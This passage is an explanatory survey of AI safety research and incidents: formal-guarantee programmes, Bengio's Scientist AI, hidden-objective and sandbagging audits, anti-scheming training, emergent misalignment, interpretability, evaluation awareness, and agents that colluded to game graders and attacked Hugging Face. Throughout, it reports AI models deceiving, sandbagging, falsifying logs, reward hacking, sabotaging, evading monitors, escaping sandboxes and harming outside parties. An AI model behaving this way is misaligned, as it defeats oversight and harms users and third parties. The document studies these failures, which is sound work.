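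Their guarantee has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would do to the world, including how uncertain that description is.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of a blackout.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

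An AI that controls an electricity grid shows how the parts fit together. The world model contains the physics of the grid and a range of possible demand and equipment faults, and the specification sets limits on voltage and frequency. To show that the grid always returns to a stable state, the verifier can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the grid settles, as a pendulum's energy does until it comes to rest. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check, so an AI can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it.

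The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. This makes the approach compatible with the systems companies already build, but it also makes every guarantee only as good as the world model and specification behind it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can read, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest level needs no model because the specification would have to hold in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. Engineers already write good specifications for aircraft controllers and drones, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise.

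### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only if a "gatekeeper" checks its outputs.

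The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme cancelled a competition for a team that would train specialised AI to use its tools, because Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It put the £18 million for that work into the tools instead.

In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann also says the programme changed partly because international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. It aims instead to make society more resilient. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, though he remains an adviser.

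According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned second phase on physical systems such as energy and transport, although the first-phase projects will finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another funding deadline of 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The programme ends in late 2027.

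The new focus has good precedents. A US defence research programme called HACMS used formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), on real vehicles. Ammann reports that the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The human labour of writing proofs limited such projects, but AI can now do much of that work.

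But secure software achieves less than the original plan was meant to. It can make it harder for a misaligned AI to break out of its computer or attack a water system, but it does not show that the AI is aligned or that its advice is safe to follow.

### Scientist AI and the cautious committee

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is trying to build a system that could predict the effects of an AI's actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and a separate program would block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the system.

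In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had already worked out how such a predictor might limit risk without knowing which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates, a mistaken majority can outvote that member. If it always follows the most worried member, it will never underestimate the risk, but an absurd theory could veto everything. Their bound on the risk therefore accounts for how well the data support each theory.

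A theory's posterior probability is its probability after the data have come in, proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted those data. For each theory, the method multiplies the posterior by the chance of harm that the theory predicts. It then adopts the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. Here is an invented case:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
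|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The average prediction is a 15.6% chance of harm, but the cautious method follows theory C and uses 90%. If new data reduce C's posterior to 1% and raise A's to 69%, B has the largest product, and the cautious estimate falls to 20%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this estimate will be at least as high as the chance of harm under the true theory. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero, and that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. An AI that acts on the world changes the source of its own data, so they also prove a version without the assumptions about the observations.

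In that version, the method ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory with at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it, then uses the highest harm estimate among the kept theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never too low, if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The condition is demanding. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and people want 99% confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million. Almost any theory can then block an action, unless the data have made that theory extremely improbable.

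An experiment with a simple game showed the same difficulty. In each of 10,000 rounds, an agent made up to 25 choices among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the round. With a very small α, the safeguard prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of the riskier options. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging the theories.

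Even a safeguard given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that limit carry a total risk of about 93%. A limit on each action is therefore not enough for an AI that acts millions of times.

### Could the predictor itself be dishonest?

The harm bound assumes that someone can calculate the posterior. In practice a neural network would have to approximate it, and the network might have developed goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's first formal safety case, addresses this problem.

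Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, including text that expresses ambition or deceit. LawZero would instead label most text as a record that somebody said something, and train the predictor to explain why they said it. For example, "the drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer said the drug is safe", and the predictor would estimate separately how likely the drug is to be safe.

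The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never select a predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. The predictor can forecast that predicting a bank run would start one, but training doesn't reward it for starting the run.

The resulting bound has the form

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

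The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false assurances, or a few extremely large ones, and very few predictors would produce such a pattern by chance. They expect *C* to be small because the training never rewards harmful consequences. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity in a capable system.

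A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a related objection to the original proposal, arguing that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself and that something equivalent to persistent goals could emerge wherever its model of the world was wrong. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also predicts that the design will have the same alignment failures as AI agents.

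Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that a hidden goal-seeking process might steer its safety judgements. They reply that such a process would still have to produce the rare pattern of coordinated errors. This brings the dispute back to *C*, because the critics worry that training for great predictive skill might favour that pattern by accident.

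The safety case also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and agents that other developers build on top of the predictor. It measures safety against the best conclusion from the available data, which may miss a danger. The step that labels the text so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero's *Research* lists one experiment so far, on existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters during one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This is useful evidence about evaluation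 awareness, but it does not show that a Scientist AI would be accurate or honest.

In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said he was "more than ever convinced" that completely trustworthy machines are possible. His plan would still have people rely on an AI's judgement of risk, but unlike the AI used in automated alignment research, this AI would have no goals, if the theory is right.

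### Can anyone verify a program as complex as an AI?

A common objection to all such guarantees is based on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden command, we could use it to tell whether any program *P* ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs *P* with its outputs disconnected and sends the forbidden command when *P* finishes, then run the checker on the new program. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

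But safety engineers do not need to judge every program. They can write a program with a proof in mind, as the designers of seL4 did, and refuse to run any program without a proof. This will exclude some safe programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety. The theorem also does not apply directly to a single calculation by a neural network, because that calculation always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Proofs about neural networks are difficult because the networks are large and it is hard to say how they should behave.

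Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the broader doubt that people may be unable to predict the actions of an AI more intelligent than themselves. A guarantee doesn't always require such predictions. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move, but a simple program that checks moves against the rules can ensure that it is legal. Safety in the world is harder to guarantee because it depends on an action's consequences, and the more serious objection concerns these.

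### The missing model of the world and of harm

Nobody has a trustworthy formal model of the world or a formal definition of harm that covers everything people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the first problem in three ways.

They first say that a model can include its own uncertainty. If its chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is proved safe stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but errors add up quickly. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error per step, the guarantee after 10,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires knowing that the chance of error per step is at most about one in a million.

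They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. Such models may be possible, but one inside a powerful AI doesn't help people who cannot read it or have no reason to trust it.

Finally, proponents point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but stating them doesn't make them true, and a proof may lead people to trust them more than is justified.

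Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of people might amount to a human-level AI. They suggest requiring the guarantee to hold for every human reaction in a wide range, without predicting which one will occur. That works for a braking system, which must be safe whatever the pedestrian does. For an AI that gives advice, the range would have to include people who misuse or misunderstand the advice, and a strict verifier might approve almost nothing.

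A further problem is that an AI learns about harm from records. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a signal means harm has occurred with the theory that it means someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If an AI then tampers with the records, the new data will favour the wrong theory. A sufficiently cautious predictor would consider both theories and could treat tampering itself as harmful, but people would have to include tampering in their definition of harm.

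### What the machine-checked proofs of 2026 change

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that further computer checks confirmed both the original and a later 76,000-line version.

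The case shows that people can safely accept work from an AI they do not understand or trust, even on a problem that no human expert had been able to solve. They need to trust only the statement of the theorem and the checker, a small program that other people can inspect. An AI with hidden goals could not have made a false theorem pass a sound checker.

This is an advantage over the experiments in which Anthropic's agents raised their test scores by cheating. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a program must be correct in all cases, not just the ones somebody thought to test. The achievement also weakens the old objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour. Developers could ask AI systems to prove the security of far more of the software that hospitals, power companies and AI laboratories depend on.

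But the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to specify. Its formal statement takes a few lines, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Specifying even modest software involves many more choices. An AI asked for a firewall that provably lets no attack through could write one that blocks all traffic. It could also write one that meets every stated requirement but leaks a password through the timing of its replies, if nobody thought to forbid that. The buyer also needs evidence that the proof applies to the software actually running on the machine.

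Ammann therefore expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and ARIA's programme includes building tools that help people find gaps in both. It also includes research on how the people affected should choose acceptable levels of risk, which no proof can settle. AI systems can help by drafting specifications and searching for counterexamples. If people cannot tell whether a draft matches what they mean, they again face the problem of judging an AI's work, although a specification is usually much shorter than the system it governs.

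## Laboratory experiments in human-led alignment research

Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing language models. People choose the question and can check the answer, often because they gave the model the flaw they are studying. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. They can use it to measure how often auditors find a hidden goal, or how much a training method reduces deception, without relying on an AI's judgement.

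### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others too. It had apparently acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and they trained it further not to disclose that objective.

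Four teams had three days to investigate. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models instead of one. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

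An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the auditing, but the researchers knew the right answer in every case. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It always had ordinary conversation available, and in most conditions one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
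| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked only when a second AI supplied a varied set of prompts. When the agent had the same techniques but no second AI, it did no better than with conversation, partly because it often didn't use them. The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because models reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

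Success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour and learned to hide it. Average success was 51.3% on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally acquired hidden goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training leaves recognisable traces.

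Human auditors did badly when other people tried to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. Sandbagging matters because companies decide which safeguards a model needs partly by measuring its dangerous abilities. A red team built five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

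The "blue team" had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

In the game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, but a developer could still use the training to measure a model's true ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may not work on a model that underperforms for its own reasons, since a password controlled the sandbagging in their models.

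### Training against covert behaviour

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to train AI models not to act covertly. They taught two OpenAI models a short set of written principles against deceiving people or acting covertly, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then ran 26 kinds of test in which a model could lie, secretly break a rule or deliberately underperform.

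| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The last two columns suggest that the models may have partly learned to recognise tests. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions in that experiment rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

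Stated awareness therefore affected behaviour, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Removing it less than doubled the rate of covert actions, whereas the training had cut the rate about thirtyfold. However, the researchers could edit only what the models wrote down, so they could not measure the effect of any awareness the models left unstated.

To test how deep the change went, they also trained a model to sabotage a hypothetical successor, then gave it the training against covert behaviour. The Decoder reports that this training suppressed the sabotage but did not erase it, because adversarial prompts could bring it back. In another experiment, later training for performance alone undid some of the gains, which is a practical problem because companies train for performance all the time.

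A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), examined o3 at different points in its ordinary training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about who might be checking or scoring the work, beyond anything the task mentions. While OpenAI was training o3 purely for ability, the share of alignment tests in which it remarked that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. OpenAI then compared the model at the end of that stage with the version it released:

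| Test | Misaligned actions | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 95.2% → 0.7% | 54.9% → 2.7% |
| Underperforming when a high score would block release | 1.7% → 10.8% | 23.5% → 54.5% |

The same training appears highly successful in one test and harmful in the other. In the test where it appears successful, the model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about who was checking. OpenAI could not yet tell which.

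If a model's reasoning shows no awareness of being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model behaves the same way without oversight. A later experiment, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), studied a model whose behaviour depended on whether anyone was overseeing it, a tendency that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could strengthen. On one benchmark, that model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6–23% for the original model and a comparison model.

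### How narrow bad training spreads

Developers also need to know how a model might become misaligned when nobody intends it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered one way this can happen, called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The researchers trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

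In the comparison groups, models trained to write secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that a model learns what kind of assistant would behave as the examples do, and then acts like that assistant elsewhere.

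*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found a similar effect in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests in real training environments they knew could be cheated. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more deceptive in general. When asked to help with a safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

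Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misalignment. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This technique, which they call inoculation prompting, fits the explanation above, since cheating with permission gives a model no evidence that it is the sort of system that betrays its users.

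*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes another remedy, which OpenAI found. Training an affected model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. Remedies that need so little training are encouraging, although they work best when developers know that something has gone wrong.

Emergent misalignment does not explain every case of covert behaviour. OpenAI looked for it in the version of o3 that falsified logs and did not find it. That model had rarely cheated successfully in training, and its reasoning contained no malicious persona. A developer who watched only for the signs that Betley's group discovered would have missed the model's covert behaviour.

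### Reading a model's internals

All these experiments judge a model by what it does or writes. Interpretability looks at the calculations in between. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, which researchers can find by comparing examples. For the concept of being tested, the direction could be

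*v* = (average activations on test prompts) − (average activations on ordinary conversations)

Researchers can use *v* to build a linear probe, which detects the concept by measuring how far the activations on a new prompt point in that direction. They can also steer the model by adding *v* to its activations or subtracting it while the model is running, and see whether behaviour changes. When they do not know which concepts to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or AI systems then label each feature by examining the text that activates it.

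Anthropic used steering to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well in audits because it recognised them. During automated audits, Anthropic suppressed a direction labelled "Testing vs. Conversation". The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the change. The model's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, describes the experiment in a passage that appears in a discussion on Ivanov's page.

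When the direction was suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did under normal conditions, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on an internal representation of being tested. A behavioural test alone could not have shown this so directly. However, a direction may represent several concepts, and the model may also recognise tests in ways this direction does not capture.

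Interpretability has a mixed record in blind audits. One *AuditBench* model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditing agent discovered this through conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and discover the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. With each of two tools that did not look inside the model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder produced relevant features, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

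Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the *AuditBench* models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on the models with the stricter training against confession. In the sandbagging game, linear probes detected deception in one sandbagger that behaved convincingly, but the red team's double negatives also triggered them. So far the tools have been more useful for finding where to look than for judging whether a model is safe.

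### Full understanding or practical tools

Researchers disagree about whether this is a temporary weakness. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had come to doubt that interpretability alone could reliably find a deceptive AI, but thought it would be useful as one safeguard among several.

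Nanda's team accordingly moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It would instead start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and measure success on a task with a checkable result. One reason was that, when the team had tried to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, simple linear probes had worked better on unfamiliar data than sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to reveal the model's own concepts.

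Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that people who know why a system works can predict what it will do in new circumstances. He compares this to debugging, where finding the cause of a bug lets a programmer do more than suppressing the symptom does. He also thinks the field is progressing. His team had trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero, and could trace how they performed simple tasks through circuits small enough for a person to follow.

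Those models are tiny and inefficient by commercial standards, so Gao's evidence shows that full understanding is possible in simple cases, but gives little indication of when it might be possible for the models companies sell. The audits favour Nanda's approach for the next few years. But partial tools cannot establish that a model has no hidden goal, which was the attraction of full understanding. A probe can show that a known sign of deception is absent, but cannot rule out a kind of deception that nobody has thought to look for.

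Practical interpretability also requires access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) points out that outside evaluators detect evaluation awareness mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, when companies choose to share it. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness, which is a reason to let evaluators examine the internals as well.

### Models that recognise tests

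Evaluation awareness could undermine nearly every experiment described so far, as well as many decisions outside the laboratory. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Evaluation awareness has become a bigger problem. For Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in the institute's alignment test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in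 such a test in 96% of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a misaligned AI misbehaves in a fifth of the situations it believes to be real, and never in one that it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, its chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving is

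(1 − 0.2 × (1 − *r*))¹⁰⁰

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 50% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 96% | 45% |
| 99% | 82% |

Testing therefore remains informative if a model fails to recognise half the tests, but loses most of its value if the model recognises nearly all of them. In practice, models often suspect a test without being sure, and the suspicion doesn't always change what they do. Anthropic wants its models to notice tests and behave the same way regardless. cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of whether Mythos 5.2 does so, because it reports how often awareness of a test influenced a choice but doesn't estimate how much better or worse it made the choice.

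Two other studies suggest that the answer varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on most of the tests in the same collection, while on other work it appeared to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. Its excellent scores on the tests may partly reflect how easy the traps were to spot.

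*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its behaviour, but telling it the purpose of the test made a large one. Its behaviour improved when the stated purpose was correct and worsened when it was incorrect.

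A model that wrongly thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would respect in real work. Test results can therefore make a model's behavior look worse or better than it would be in real work, so developers cannot correct them by a fixed amount. They have to find out what each model thinks each test measures.

Reading a model's reasoning, the obvious way to do this, is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK institute's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes,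 compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Newer models were also better at keeping a subject out of their reasoning when asked, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

The institute also measured whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring still works, but with a smaller margin than before.

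Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects that the scenario is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this after Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the UK institute's tests. In simulated repeats, the model often convinced itself with poor arguments that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its suspicion therefore did not fully excuse the attacks, and the investigators advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as evidence of misalignment.

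Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. The improvement may have come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

### From weak systems to superintelligence

Even if no model could recognise an experiment, its results might not apply to much stronger systems. But Amodei, who also proposes pacing development, regards current models as a rich source of insight, and the work on emergent misalignment supports him. Experiments on real systems showed that training a model on insecure code could make it malicious, and that permission to cheat could make it more trustworthy. Few people would have guessed either result from theory alone. The original finding in GPT-4o also helped others recognise a similar effect in training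 much closer to what companies use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, do not expect such successes to carry over to AI that could defeat humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that once such an AI exists, a method has to work on the first attempt, under conditions that nobody has been able to test. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

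The conditions differ in more than the system's intelligence. A weak system gains little by rebelling because people would stop it, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could win. Methods may also depend on weaknesses that later systems lack. For example, researchers can study metagaming because models still write much of it down, which OpenAI gives as a reason to study it now.

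The experiments are better at ruling methods out than at showing that they will keep working. If auditors cannot find a password-triggered fault in Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, they should not expect the same methods to expose a superintelligence that is hiding its goals. Finding the fault would be weaker evidence that the methods would work on a superintelligence. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about reassuring results. But experiments can also show developers that a safety plan is bad before they rely on it, a use that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to underrate.

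Researchers could test part of the disagreement by predicting how well each method will work on the next generation of models before they try it. A long run of accurate predictions would strengthen Amodei's case. So far, the UK institute's results count against his case, because some forms of oversight weakened faster than the institute's researchers expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every such success and still object that none of them covers the step that matters, from AI that cannot defeat humanity to AI that can. The larger that step is, the stronger their objection. If the first AI able to defeat humanity is only slightly more capable than systems people have studied for years, the results need to hold only a little beyond what researchers have checked. If recursive self-improvement carries AI past that point within months, developers would be relying on experiments with systems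 very different from the one they have built.

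## Incidents and outside reviews: how safeguards and defences hold in use

Some evidence of how AI systems behave outside planned experiments came by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over several days in July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked it, although nobody had asked them to. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

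OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a practice target. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

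Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the exercises. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

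The agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and moved through its internal systems until the company shut them out on 13 July. They continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that. Nobody has published an independent estimate of the damage, because METR and OpenAI agreed to leave the extent of the breach out of the investigation. An earlier sign of trouble was that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

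OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. According to METR, about 95% of the agents ran on the prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

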